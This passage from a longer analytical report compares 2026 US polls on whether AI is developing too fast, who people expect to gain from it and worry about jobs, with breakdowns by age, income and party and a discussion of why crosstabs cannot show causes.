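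A similar share may have had no opinion on the pace question. If it was 24%, excluding those respondents would raise the "too quickly" figure to 58%, close to Fox's. If it was 35%, the figure would be 68%, a little above AP-NORC's. To match YouGov's 71%, about 38% of respondents would need to have had no opinion, which is high but not far above what Public First found on data centers.

The figures for voters also support this. In the Politico poll, 49% of people who voted for Harris in 2024 and 46% of Trump voters said AI was developing too quickly. Both are above the overall 44%, so the figure for everyone else must be lower. It would be about 38% if each candidate's voters made up just under a third of adults, as in YouGov's May sample. Most of the others didn't vote. Nonvoters tend to follow public affairs less closely and to answer "don't know" more often, so a popular "don't know" option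 would produce a low figure among them.

But the undecided may not account for the whole gap. Public First's results on local data centers differ from other pollsters' even among people who took a side. It found 28% against, or 43% of those who took a side. Quinnipiac University's March poll found 65% against and 24% in favor of an AI data center in their community, which puts opposition at 73% of those who took a side. Some of that difference comes from wording. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* compares questions about a data center "in their area", "in their community" and within 10 miles of home, and finds that support falls as the building gets closer. Some may come from timing, since opposition was growing. The rest could reflect how Public First recruits or weights its respondents, which could also be lowering its "too fast" figure.

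Politico's 44% therefore isn't good evidence that fewer than half of Americans with an opinion think AI is moving too fast. It also can't confirm the higher figures without the percentages for the other answers.

### Quinnipiac's question about surprise

In March, when Quinnipiac University asked about the pace of AI development, 51% said it was "faster than you expected", 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast, with 4% giving no answer. The 51% has often appeared alongside YouGov's 71%, and *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reported it as part of the YouGov poll. But Quinnipiac's question measures how the pace compares with people's expectations, not whether they think it is too fast.

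Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points after allowing for weighting. Live interviewers called randomly generated landline and cell phone numbers. The pace question was fourth among the published AI questions, after ones on how much people knew about AI, how excited they were about it and how concerned they were.

People answering Quinnipiac's question compare AI's pace with what they expected, so their answers don't show whether they like that pace. An engineer who has waited years for better AI tools might be delighted to say "faster than I expected". Someone who has long predicted a reckless race between companies would say "about as fast", and might be very alarmed. Someone who answers "not as fast" could be relieved.

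Four in five respondents to the poll were very or somewhat concerned about AI, while 51% said its pace had exceeded their expectations. At least 29% of respondents were therefore concerned about AI without being surprised by its pace.

The results by income also suggest that people can find AI's pace faster than expected without disapproving of it. In households earning more than $200,000 a year, 52% were very or somewhat excited about AI, compared with 29% in households earning under $50,000. Yet the two groups were about equally likely to say AI was moving faster than expected (49% and 48%). If that answer expressed disapproval, it should have been less common in the richer group. The groups are small enough for these numbers to be several points out, and surprise does seem somewhat related to worry, since women were more likely than men both to be concerned and to find the pace faster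 than expected.

Expectations, the standard of comparison in Quinnipiac's question, also change over time. If people come to expect rapid progress, fewer will say "faster than I expected", even if AI speeds up and they like it less. A fall in the 51% in a future poll therefore wouldn't mean that people had become more comfortable with AI. For the same reasons, the 51% and the 71% are not low and high estimates of the same opinion.

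### How many Americans think AI is too fast, and did that change in 2026?

Excluding Politico, the polls found that 59% to 71% of respondents think AI is moving too fast. Among those who gave an opinion, the range is 60% to 75%. "About two-thirds" is a fair summary for all adults. YouGov's 71% is the highest unadjusted figure, probably in part because its respondents couldn't say they weren't sure.

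The size of the lead is less sensitive to wording. "Too fast" led "about right" by at least 26 points in each of the five polls with a full set of answers. In Pew's poll, "too quickly" would still have led by 63% to 35% even if everyone who wasn't sure had called the pace about right. No more than 8% in any of the five polls thought AI was moving too slowly.

The evidence for a change during 2026 is weak, because no two of the polls used the same question, and different pairs suggest opposite trends. "Too fast" fell from 71% in YouGov's early May poll to 64% in AP-NORC's September poll, but it rose from 59% to 64% between Fox's January poll and AP-NORC's. The Fox and AP-NORC polls are more alike, since both named the United States and left few people without an opinion. But Fox asked voters about the use of AI and AP-NORC asked all adults about its development, so that rise isn't reliable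 either. The best-matched pair, Pew in February and YouGov at the end of May, shows almost no change.

Pollsters who did repeat questions found broad opinion of AI fairly stable over the same months. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports a 12-point rise in opposition to local data centers between spring and summer, but no significant change in the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country, which was 39% in summer. Economist/YouGov polls asked about AI's effect on the economy in February and again at the end of May. The share expecting a mostly negative effect went from 45% (the figure Draeger reports) to 41%, a change within sampling error. The share expecting a mostly positive effect was 17% both times. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in June, compared with 50%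 a year earlier.

None of these questions is about pace, so they are only indirect evidence. People are also unlikely to have become calmer about the speed of AI by September, when, as Ortutay and Sanders note, even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. The seven-point gap between YouGov and AP-NORC more likely comes from differences in the questions and panels than from a change in opinion. A real shift of up to about five points in either direction could have gone unnoticed, and a pollster would need to repeat its own pace question word for word to detect one.

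## Expected winners and losers, and worry about jobs

In the May poll, 64% thought it unlikely that AI would benefit everyone, and 51% were somewhat or very worried that it would replace jobs their families depend on. Neither figure shows who people think will benefit. In another pollster's survey of American workers, about half said business owners and executives would benefit from AI at work.

### What the shared-gains question can show

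YouGov asked about gains for "everyone", so the 64% who were doubtful include both people who expect AI to leave out only a few and people who expect all the money to go to a few billionaires. If "everyone" is taken literally, it is surprising that 36% answered "likely", since hardly any technology has benefited everyone. Many of them presumably took the word to mean ordinary people in general. If the doubters did too, they were more pessimistic than the literal wording implies. There is no way to tell which reading was more common, so the safest conclusion is that few people are confident of widely shared gains, which only 8% called very likely.

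Majorities in all three party groups and every age group told YouGov that universal gains from AI were unlikely. Democrats chose "very unlikely" most often, at 48%, compared with 40% of independents and 31% of Republicans. Adults under 30 were the most hopeful, but only 45% of them thought universal gains likely.

Some of this doubt may have little to do with AI. In December 2025 Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests how far political videos raise support for Democrats, asked 6,265 people about the American economy in general, and 64% thought it was rigged for the elite while 26% thought it was mostly fair. People who think the economy is rigged would probably doubt that the gains from any new industry will reach everyone. A pollster could test this by asking half a sample about AI and the other half about something like foreign trade.

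Blue Rose also asked a question similar to YouGov's. In March it asked 2,716 people how much they trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will create "economic productivity that benefits everyone". Of these, 36% trusted the statement, 56% distrusted it and 8% weren't sure. In YouGov's poll, the same share, 36%, thought universal gains likely. The match suggests that mentioning leaders, which could have made people more suspicious, made little difference.

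People can also expect AI to produce gains but doubt that they will be shared. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports an online survey of more than 7,300 adults that the data company CivicScience ran for Axios in October. Positive answers led by 10 points on whether AI will lead to faster economic growth, but negative answers led by 30 points on whether it will create more jobs. These expectations are consistent if companies use AI to produce more with fewer workers.

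People were gloomier when YouGov asked at the end of May about AI's effect on the economy as a whole. The wording may explain the difference, since "growth" suggests output and profits, while "the economy" may also make people think of jobs and prices.

### Who people expect to gain

YouGov did not ask in any of its four questions whether high earners or technology companies would benefit from AI, although some news coverage attributed a finding about them to the poll. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) has the most direct question on winners. In June, Ipsos asked 1,533 people with jobs or loose ties to the workforce "who will benefit from the widespread use of artificial intelligence (AI) at work".

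| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Only business owners and executives | 16% |
| Mostly business owners and executives | 35% |
| Owners, executives and workers equally | 27% |
| Mostly workers | 5% |
| Only workers | 1% |
| Nobody | 14% |

The sponsor was Groundwork Collaborative, which Semafor describes as a liberal group. The group has a view on the subject, but this question is fair because it offers answers in both directions and a middle option. Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses. The question covers only the workplace, and it doesn't list technology companies as a separate group. It also leaves out retired people and consumers, who might gain from better medicine or cheaper services.

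In another, less balanced question in the survey, Ipsos asked respondents to choose between two predictions about AI in American workplaces. The first was that it would improve work by freeing people from repetitive tasks, and the second was that it would make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers. Respondents chose the second prediction by 67% to 30%, but it combines two complaints, so a person who expects fewer but more pleasant jobs has no good answer.

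In March, a survey by Quinnipiac University and its schools of computing and business asked whether the people or organizations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Only 5% said yes, while 47% said no and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. People who felt they knew more about AI were more likely to say no. Among those who claimed to know a great deal, 64% said no and 9% said yes. People who feel unrepresented could still expect to gain from a product whose makers don't share their interests.

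In a poll for CBS News (2026) on 13–15 May, just after the Economist/YouGov poll, YouGov asked 2,064 adults separately about four possible aims of AI companies. Most thought the companies were encouraging AI's use to replace human workers (78%) and to give themselves more power (78%), but also to make scientific and medical advances (71%) and to make tasks easier (68%). At least 46% must have said yes to both replacing workers and making tasks easier, so many people expect AI to be useful and also think its makers want it to take jobs.

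In March, Blue Rose asked 6,594 people whether the government should give priority to helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, or to encouraging those companies to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%. Both options assume that AI will eliminate jobs, so the results show which side people favor but not which side they expect to win.

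Just Capital, which surveys the public about how companies behave, ran its own poll for *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*. In that poll, 65% agreed that everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Many fewer of YouGov's respondents expected everyone to benefit.

Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

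The most detailed list of expected losers comes from a June survey of just over 2,500 working-class voters, which the research firm Justice Research Group ran for Working Families Power, a progressive campaign group. According to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, majorities expected AI to hurt truckers and delivery drivers, retail and service workers, office staff, and writers and designers. For teachers and healthcare support workers, "hurt" was the most common answer but fell short of half. These voters expect AI to hurt manual workers as well as people with desk jobs.

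### Does job worry depend on income?

In the May poll, 56% of respondents with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they and their families depend on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes.

YouGov's write-up doesn't give the size of the two groups, so testing the gap requires an assumption. Suppose 40% of the sample had incomes under $50,000, 50% had higher incomes and 10% didn't say. After weighting, the whole sample is worth about 783 people, which would make the groups worth about 313 and 392. The standard errors are then:

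- lower incomes: √(0.56 × 0.44 / 313) = 2.8 points
- higher incomes: √(0.47 × 0.53 / 392) = 2.5 points

The margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(2.8² + 2.5²), or 7.4 points. The nine-point gap is larger than that, so it probably isn't due to chance alone, but the true difference could be from about 2 to 16 points.

The result holds under somewhat harsher assumptions. The lower-income group may include more of the unregistered citizens whose answers YouGov weighted heavily, which would reduce its effective size, but that size would have to fall from 313 to about 167 before the margin reached nine points. YouGov also compared many groups on several questions, so a few of those comparisons will pass this kind of test by luck.

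Even if the gap is exactly nine points, it is modest, and nearly half of the better-off group was worried too. That group is also broad, since it includes both families living on $55,000 and families living on $500,000. Age may explain some of the gap, because adults under 30 worried more than average and tend to earn less.

Quinnipiac found a different pattern when it asked employed people whether AI might make their own jobs obsolete.

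| Household income | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 14% | 16% | 30% |
| $50,000–$100,000 | 12% | 20% | 32% |
| $100,000–$200,000 | 8% | 23% | 31% |
| Over $200,000 | 6% | 15% | 21% |

Total concern hardly changes until incomes pass $200,000, but strong concern falls steadily as income rises. The income groups are small, drawn from a sample of 800 workers, so differences of a few points mean little. Concern also seems to vary with the type of work, at 32% among white-collar workers and 22% among blue-collar workers.

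Workers in low-income households are also the least likely to use AI in their jobs. 11% of those in households earning under $50,000 did so, compared with 62% in households earning over $200,000. Poorer families' extra worry in the YouGov poll may therefore reflect how badly they would cope without a job more than how likely AI is to take it. YouGov's phrase "depend upon" encourages people to think about how they would cope.

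Workers in the Ipsos survey differed more over whether AI would improve their jobs than over whether it would replace them. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 10% of workers earning under $50,000 thought AI would replace their jobs, compared with 5% of high earners. Among Black workers, 12% expected this, compared with 4% of white workers. Four in ten workers earning more than $100,000 thought AI would improve their jobs. The figure for low earners is less certain. Semafor reports that 19% of those earning under $50,000 expected an improvement, but Groundwork gives 19% as the figure for workers with a high school education. Both may be correct, or one of them may have confused the groups.

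### Fewer jobs in the country, but not mine

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. YouGov (2026) asked about this in February, and three other pollsters asked similar questions during the year. The Pew figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the highest figure, from a survey for Bentley University.

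| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Fewer | More | Little or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, February | Jobs available in the US | 63% | 7% | 12% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Job opportunities for people | 70% | 7% | 18% |
| Pew, June | US jobs over the next 20 years | 71% | 5% | 10% |
| Gallup | US jobs over the next 10 years | 79% | Not given | Not given |

The polls differ partly because the share of people without an opinion varied. Among those who chose one of the three answers, 77% in YouGov's poll, 74% in Quinnipiac's and 83% in Pew's expected fewer jobs. Pew's longer period may also matter, since a person can doubt that AI will cut jobs soon and still expect it to do so by 2046.

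Three of the four pollsters found that this expectation had grown. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 56% in April 2025, Pew's from 64% in 2024 and Gallup's from 73% in 2025. YouGov found no significant change between September 2025 and February.

A question that offered a middle option produced a lower figure for pessimism about jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in June and July rated AI's likely effect on employment and jobs over ten years. A negative effect was expected by 58% and a positive one by 12%, while 23% said the good and bad effects would be equal.

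People are less worried when the question is about themselves. YouGov noted this when it compared the 51% who were somewhat or very worried about their families' jobs in May with the 63% who expected fewer US jobs in February. But the family figure would be higher than the national one if it included people who were "slightly worried", and expecting job losses isn't the same as worrying about them.

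Pairs of questions from the same survey are better evidence, even though the wording of each pair still differs.

| Poll (2026) | The country | Oneself or one's family |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | 70% expect fewer job opportunities | 30% of workers are concerned about their own jobs becoming obsolete |
| Blue Rose, March | 77% are concerned about AI eliminating industries faster than new ones appear | 56% are concerned about AI costing them or a relative a job within a year |
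| YouGov, end of May | 41% expect a negative effect on the economy | 35% expect a negative effect on their own lives |
| Justice Research Group, June | 73% are worried about US job losses | 62% are concerned about effects on themselves or people close to them |
| Ipsos, June | 67% expect AI to make work worse | 30% of workers expect it to replace or worsen their own jobs |

The personal figure is lower in every pair, by 6 to 40 points. The gap is largest where the personal question covers only the respondent's own job. Including relatives probably raises the personal figure. Konduparty (2026) reports that 53% of respondents in a June Reuters/Ipsos poll worried about AI putting them or someone in their household out of work, close to YouGov's 51%.

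Much of the gap between personal and national answers is consistent with good reasoning. If AI were about to eliminate one job in ten, everyone could correctly predict fewer jobs while nine workers in ten correctly expected to keep theirs. A 60-year-old may expect mass unemployment in 2046 but plan to be retired by then. Some people also have no job to lose. In the Annenberg survey's spring wave, 29% of adults worried about losing their jobs or hours to AI, but 30% weren't working. Among those who were working, 41% were worried.

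People also know their own jobs in detail. A plumber or a school secretary knows which of their tasks a chatbot couldn't do, but probably learns about other people's work from the news, which covers layoffs more than jobs that stay the same.

Optimism about oneself probably plays a part as well. YouGov notes that on many topics besides AI, Americans tend to be more positive about their own lives than about other people's. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said of the university's poll that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. None of these polls can show how much of the gap comes from such optimism and how much from accurate knowledge, because nobody yet knows whose jobs AI will take.

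The answers are also poor estimates of risk. In Blue Rose's March survey, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about a job loss for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it includes job losses caused by AI. Naming AI probably makes the danger easier to imagine.

### Who has lost or gained work so far

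Economists disagree about whether AI is reducing employment. McClain and Park write that many warn it threatens jobs, while others, including Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, argue that it creates them.

The main evidence of losses comes from employers. Companies attributed 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025, 12 times as many as two years earlier, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*. In April 2026 alone, they attributed about two-fifths as many cuts to AI as in all of 2025. These figures may overstate AI's role, since executives may find it easier to attribute cuts to new technology than to admit to weak sales or earlier overhiring.

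Laid-off workers, by contrast, named AI as the main reason only 1% of the time, according to a Gallup finding cited by Just Capital. Just Capital also cites a Reuters report that AI was having a muted effect on wages and workers. But laid-off workers may not know why the company cut their jobs. Layoff figures also leave out positions that companies never fill. If a firm uses AI instead of hiring a graduate, nobody loses a job, but graduates have one fewer job to apply for.

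Some work is already moving from people to AI without layoffs. In July, the research group Epoch AI (2026) worked with Ipsos to survey 1,106 employed adults about ten kinds of task. One in five said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common, at 7%. Epoch AI cautions that replacing people on a task doesn't necessarily mean replacing them altogether. But a freelancer who used to do the data analysis might still have lost income.

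Personal reports can make job losses seem more common than they are. Berkowitz cites an August survey by Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI *or knew someone who had*. If 1% of young adults had lost a job this way, and each young adult knew 30 others well enough to hear about it, about 26% would know at least one person who had. The survey result is therefore compatible with a small number of losses.

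AI is also creating work in construction and in running data centers. The Washington Times (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which puts the jobs lost to AI at about 12,700 and the jobs created through AI data centers at 119,900. The newspaper adds that some companies that replaced writers, software engineers and customer service staff with AI have started rehiring after customers complained. Across the wider labor market, employers added 172,000 jobs in May, and unemployment held steady.

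The think tank's totals aren't enough to determine who has won or lost. It counted far fewer job losses than the 55,000 that companies reported for 2025, and construction jobs end when the building is finished. A customer service worker who loses a job in Ohio also gains little from a new electrician's job in Texas.

Among people who have kept their jobs, managers and professionals report more benefit from AI than other workers do. Fortune (2026) reports that about seven in ten leaders who use AI at least a few times a year say it has made them more efficient, compared with just over half of employees who don't manage others. Among AI users in managerial, healthcare and technology jobs, about six in ten say it has raised their productivity at least somewhat, compared with 45% in service jobs. This fits the expectation in the Ipsos survey that people at the top will gain most. However, these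 figures are based on workers' own views of their efficiency, and their employers may keep the financial gains.

All this evidence concerns the first few years of a fast-changing technology, while Gallup asked about the next 10 years and Pew about the next 20. Even if Slok is right that AI was adding jobs in 2026, the 71% in Pew's survey could still be right about 2046.

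## Differences by age and party, and who is pessimistic

Adults under 30 were the least likely age group in the May poll to say AI was moving too fast, but they were more worried than older people that it would replace jobs they rely on. Democrats were more pessimistic than Republicans on all three questions for which YouGov's write-up gives results by party. The table lists the write-up's figures for each group, with a dash where it gives none. "Worried" means somewhat or very worried.

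| Group | Pace of AI | Gains for everyone | Jobs they depend on | Long-term impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% too fast | 36% likely, 39% very unlikely | 51% worried | 51% pessimistic, 25% optimistic |
| Under 30 | 64% too fast, 33% right pace | 45% likely | 60% worried | 33% optimistic |
| 45–64 | — | — | — | 19% optimistic |
| 65 and older | 79% too fast | — | — | — |
| 45 and older together | — | Under a third likely | — | — |
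| Democrats | 77% too fast | 48% very unlikely | — | 59% pessimistic |
| Independents | 69% too fast | 40% very unlikely | — | 50% pessimistic |
| Republicans | 68% too fast | 31% very unlikely | — | 46% pessimistic |

### Why are younger adults both more hopeful and more worried?

Among under-30s, 64% said AI is moving "too fast", compared with about 73% of older adults. Under-30s were more likely to expect gains for everyone (45% to 34%) and to be optimistic about the long term (33% to 23%), but also more likely to worry about jobs (60% to 49%). The figures for older adults are rough estimates, calculated from the overall results and the under-30s' one-fifth share of the weighted sample. These gaps of 9 to 11 points are only slightly larger than sampling error could produce in a group as small as the under-30s.

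Younger people were also more hopeful about AI in other YouGov polls. In September 2025, 26% of under-30s expected AI to have a mostly positive effect on the economy, compared with 12% of older people. At the end of May 2026, 45% of adults under 45 said AI would affect their own lives for the better, compared with 31% of those 45 and older.

In March, a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll that called randomly generated phone numbers found much less difference by age in how concerned people were about AI. In Gen Z, the youngest group, 21% were not so concerned or not concerned at all, compared with 16% to 18% in the next three generations and 23% among people born before 1946. YouGov's panel may exaggerate how relaxed young people are, since false answers tend to be positive and are most common among respondents who claim to be young. Another possible explanation is that "concern" is a broad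 word. If young people worry more about work and older people worry more about speed, a general question could produce similar totals for both.

Greater use of AI may explain some of the hopefulness. YouGov (2026) reported in February that younger adults were more likely than older ones to have used AI. A Federal Reserve survey from October 2025, described by The Washington Times (2026), found that among workers who used generative AI on the job, more expected it to help their careers than feared it would replace them. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the heaviest users were aged 30 to 49. If using AI made people calmer about it, that group should be calmer than the under-30s. Use also doesn't easily explain why young people worry more about jobs, since the Federal Reserve's results would suggest that they worry less. And people who already like AI probably use it more, which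 may account for some of the link between use and hopefulness.

A better explanation for the job worry is that young people are looking for the entry-level work that companies may give to AI instead. A CBS News/YouGov poll taken a few days later offers some support. In it, 57% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, compared with 65% to 70% of the older age groups. Young people were less pessimistic than older people about the job market as a whole but more worried about the jobs closest to them, which makes sense if they think beginners will suffer most.

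Worry among people under 30 could also come from less secure jobs, smaller savings or dependence on a parent's job. YouGov could test whether the worry is about entry-level jobs by reporting it separately for students, people seeking a first job and people under 30 with several years' experience. If it is, worry should be highest among students and people seeking a first job.

Retirement must account for part of the gap too, since many people over 65 have no job to lose. If they made up a fifth of the sample, as they did in the CBS poll, and 30% of them were worried, then about 55% of people aged 30 to 64 were worried, a gap of only five points with the under-30s. Retirement would explain the whole gap only if about 15% of people over 65 were worried, which seems low for a question that also covers family members' jobs. Retirement also can't explain why older people were more likely to call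 the pace too fast.

Unlike these explanations, a belief that AI is powerful might account for both the hope and the worry. At the end of May, 48% of adults under 45 thought AI reasons at least as well as humans, compared with 31% of older adults. Younger adults were also more likely to expect AI to have a major impact on their lives. Someone who thinks AI can do a great deal has reason to expect both large economic gains and competition for work. An older person who thinks chatbots are overrated could reasonably expect neither and still dislike how quickly companies are pushing chatbots into daily life.

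YouGov writes that "the source of that pessimism varies with age," which goes slightly further than its figures. The results show that people's worries vary with age, but not which worry makes each age group pessimistic. To find that out, YouGov would at least have to compare pessimism among worried and unworried people of the same age.

### Is the party gap over pace growing?

Labow reported a much wider party gap in AP-NORC's poll of late September, four months after YouGov's.

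| Poll (2026) | Democrats saying too fast | Republicans saying too fast | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June, rebased | 77% | 69% | 8 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The rebased row, which assumes that 1% in each party said "too slowly", is the fairest comparison with early May and gives almost the same result. The gap between the parties appeared to narrow from nine points to five mostly because of the "don't know" option, which more Democrats than Republicans seem to have used. Public First's April poll for Politico also found a small gap of three points between Harris and Trump voters.

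AP-NORC and YouGov found nearly the same figure for Democrats, so the wider gap comes almost entirely from Republicans, who were 14 points less likely to say "too fast" than in early May.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 13-point difference between the party gaps in the YouGov and AP-NORC polls, because the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points. If Democrats and Republicans each make up about a third of YouGov's sample, the margin on its nine-point gap is about eight points. AP-NORC's April survey had margins of 3.8 points for Democrats and 4.3 for Republicans (AP-NORC, 2026). Its September sample was smaller, so those margins would have been about half a point wider, which puts the margin on its 22-point gap at a little over six points.

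The pollsters also define the parties differently, but this probably doesn't explain the wider gap either. AP-NORC's April poll counted independents who lean toward a party as members of it, leaving only 516 of 2,596 respondents outside both parties. YouGov reports independents separately, and they make up more than a third of its sample. People who only lean toward a party usually hold its typical views less strongly, so including them should narrow the gap. Leaners could have pulled the Republican figure down from 68% to 54% only if they were far less worried about AI than people who identify as Republicans.

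The question's wording is a more likely cause. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans disagree more about competition with other countries as a goal of AI policy than about protecting workers or promoting innovation. The phrase "in the U.S." in AP-NORC's question could therefore lower the share who say "too fast" more among Republicans than among Democrats, if it makes people think of the race with China. AP-NORC could test this by including the phrase for only half of its sample.

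The other possibility is that Republicans became more relaxed over the summer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken on 18–21 September, a few days before AP-NORC's, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is close to AP-NORC's, but YouGov itself had found a nine-point gap in May.

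But this was a different question, and the size of a party gap depends heavily on the question. In the early May poll, the gap was 9 points on pace, 13 on pessimism and 17 on whether shared gains were "very unlikely". In the CBS poll, which YouGov also ran in May, 78% of liberals and 56% of conservatives said AI would reduce the number of jobs, a 22-point gap. The wide gap over "very serious" risks in September could therefore have existed in May too. The groups may also differ, since the Economist/YouGov crosstabs for September cover 1,401 registered voters, while the May results cover all adult citizens.

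YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives better evidence of a growing divide over a longer period, comparing answers from 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. Liberals were slightly less likely than conservatives to be concerned in 2023, but 17 points more likely by 2026. Some of this shift could come from people changing whether they call themselves liberal or conservative, but a swing of 20 points is too large for that to be the main reason.

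Liberals and conservatives disagree more about how dangerous AI is than they did in 2023, but it isn't clear that Democrats and Republicans grew further apart between May and September on whether AI is moving too fast. Question wording probably explains at least part of the difference between the YouGov and AP-NORC results. More than half of Republicans said "too fast" in all three polls, so even the widest party gap was between a large majority and a small one.

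### What goes with pessimism

YouGov also compared people's answers on shared gains and jobs with their answers on AI's long-term impact. It published five of the figures below, and the two marked "about" are calculated from those five and the poll's overall results.

| Answer | Share of sample | Pessimistic about AI | Optimistic about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains likely | 36% | About 19% | 55% |
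| Shared gains unlikely | 64% | 69% | About 8% |
| Very worried about jobs | 25% | 74% | — |
| Somewhat or slightly worried | 51% | 48% | — |
| Not worried at all | 24% | 35% | — |

The 19% is calculated from the poll's other figures. Of the 64% who doubted shared gains, 69% were pessimists, which is 44% of the whole sample. Pessimists made up 51% of the sample, so the other 7% of the sample must come from the 36% who thought shared gains likely, and 7 out of 36 is about 19%. Rounding could move this figure by about three points either way.

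Doubt about shared gains is more closely associated with pessimism than worry about jobs is. Doubters were about 50 points more likely to be pessimistic than people who expected shared gains. People who were very worried about jobs were 39 points more likely to be pessimistic than the unworried, but that comparison leaves out the half of the sample in the middle. If the somewhat worried and the slightly worried were equally pessimistic, 61% of people in the top two worry groups were pessimists, compared with 42% in the bottom two, a gap of 19 points.

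Pessimists are therefore united much more by doubt that AI's gains will be shared than by fear about work. About seven in eight of them thought it unlikely that everyone would gain, while about one in six wasn't worried about jobs at all. The under-30s also show that job worries and pessimism don't always go together, since most of them were worried about jobs but they were the age group most hopeful about AI's long-term effects.

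The link between optimism and views on shared gains is less informative than it looks, however, because the two questions overlap. Many people would count an economy in which everyone gains as a large part of a good long-term impact on society, so some respondents were in effect answering the same question twice. The question order may have strengthened both this link and the one between optimism and views on jobs. YouGov asked about gains and jobs immediately before asking whether people were "overall" optimistic or pessimistic, which encouraged them to sum up the answers they had just given.

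### Why the crosstabs can't show what causes pessimism

YouGov writes that these factors "help explain" why pessimists outnumber optimists by two to one. This is correct if it means only that pessimism goes together with doubts about shared gains and fears about jobs. Many readers will take it to mean that those doubts and fears cause the pessimism. That may be true, but a crosstab would look the same if the pessimism caused the doubts and fears.

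Someone might dislike AI because of fake videos, or because a chatbot gave her mother bad medical advice. When a pollster asks whether AI will bring gains for everyone, she says it is unlikely because she expects little good from AI in general. Her pessimism about AI caused her doubt about the economy, but her answer looks the same in YouGov's table as that of someone who became pessimistic after thinking hard about who would own the technology.

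A third factor, such as general pessimism, could also cause both answers. The May poll's toplines show that 62% of respondents thought the country was on the wrong track and 67% thought things were out of control. People who feel that way may expect the worst from AI too. An invented example with 1,000 people shows how such a mood can link two answers that don't affect each other.

| Mood about the country | People | Doubt shared gains | Pessimistic about AI | Both |
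|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy | 600 | 480 (80%) | 420 (70%) | 336 |
| Not gloomy | 400 | 160 (40%) | 80 (20%) | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 (64%) | 500 (50%) | 368 |

Among gloomy people, 70% of those who doubt that gains will be shared are pessimistic about AI (336 of 480), the same as for gloomy people overall. Among people who aren't gloomy, 20% of doubters are pessimistic (32 of 160), again the same as for the whole group. Doubting shared gains therefore makes no difference within either group. Yet in a crosstab of all 1,000 people, 58% of doubters are pessimistic (368 of 640), compared with 37% of non-doubters (132 of 360).

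That 21-point gap is less than half the gap of about 50 points in the real poll. Gloom about the country could produce the full 50 points only if it almost completely determined people's answers about AI, which is hard to believe. A general dislike of AI, or of the companies that make it, could more easily produce a gap that large.

YouGov's figures on liberals and conservatives also suggest that gloom about the country only partly explains worry about AI. Liberals have presumably become gloomier about the country since 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and conservatives more cheerful. If that mood drove opinion of AI, worry should have risen among liberals and fallen among conservatives. It rose among liberals but stayed level among conservatives. One guess is that news about AI raised everyone's worry and a better mood offset the rise among conservatives.

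YouGov could use data it already has to test whether gloom about the country explains the 50-point gap between doubters and people who expect shared gains. It could measure the gap separately among people who think the country is on the wrong track and among those who don't. If the 50-point gap remained in both groups, gloom about the country couldn't be the explanation. But YouGov can only adjust for things it has asked about, and it didn't ask, for example, whether people like technology companies.

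Interviewing the same people several times would help show which attitude changes first. YouGov is well placed to do this because it stores its members' past answers. If people who stopped believing the gains would be shared tended to become pessimists by the next survey, and the reverse was rare, that would favor the causal reading of "help explain". It wouldn't prove it, though, because a wave of layoffs might change the first attitude quickly and the second slowly.

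The strongest test would be an experiment in which researchers randomly choose half of a sample to read about a realistic plan for sharing AI's profits, while the other half read something unrelated of the same length. Everyone would then say how likely they think shared gains are and whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Random assignment should put about equal numbers of gloomy people, Democrats and people who dislike chatbots in each half. If people who read about the plan thought shared gains were more likely and were less pessimistic than the other half, reading about it would have caused the difference in pessimism.

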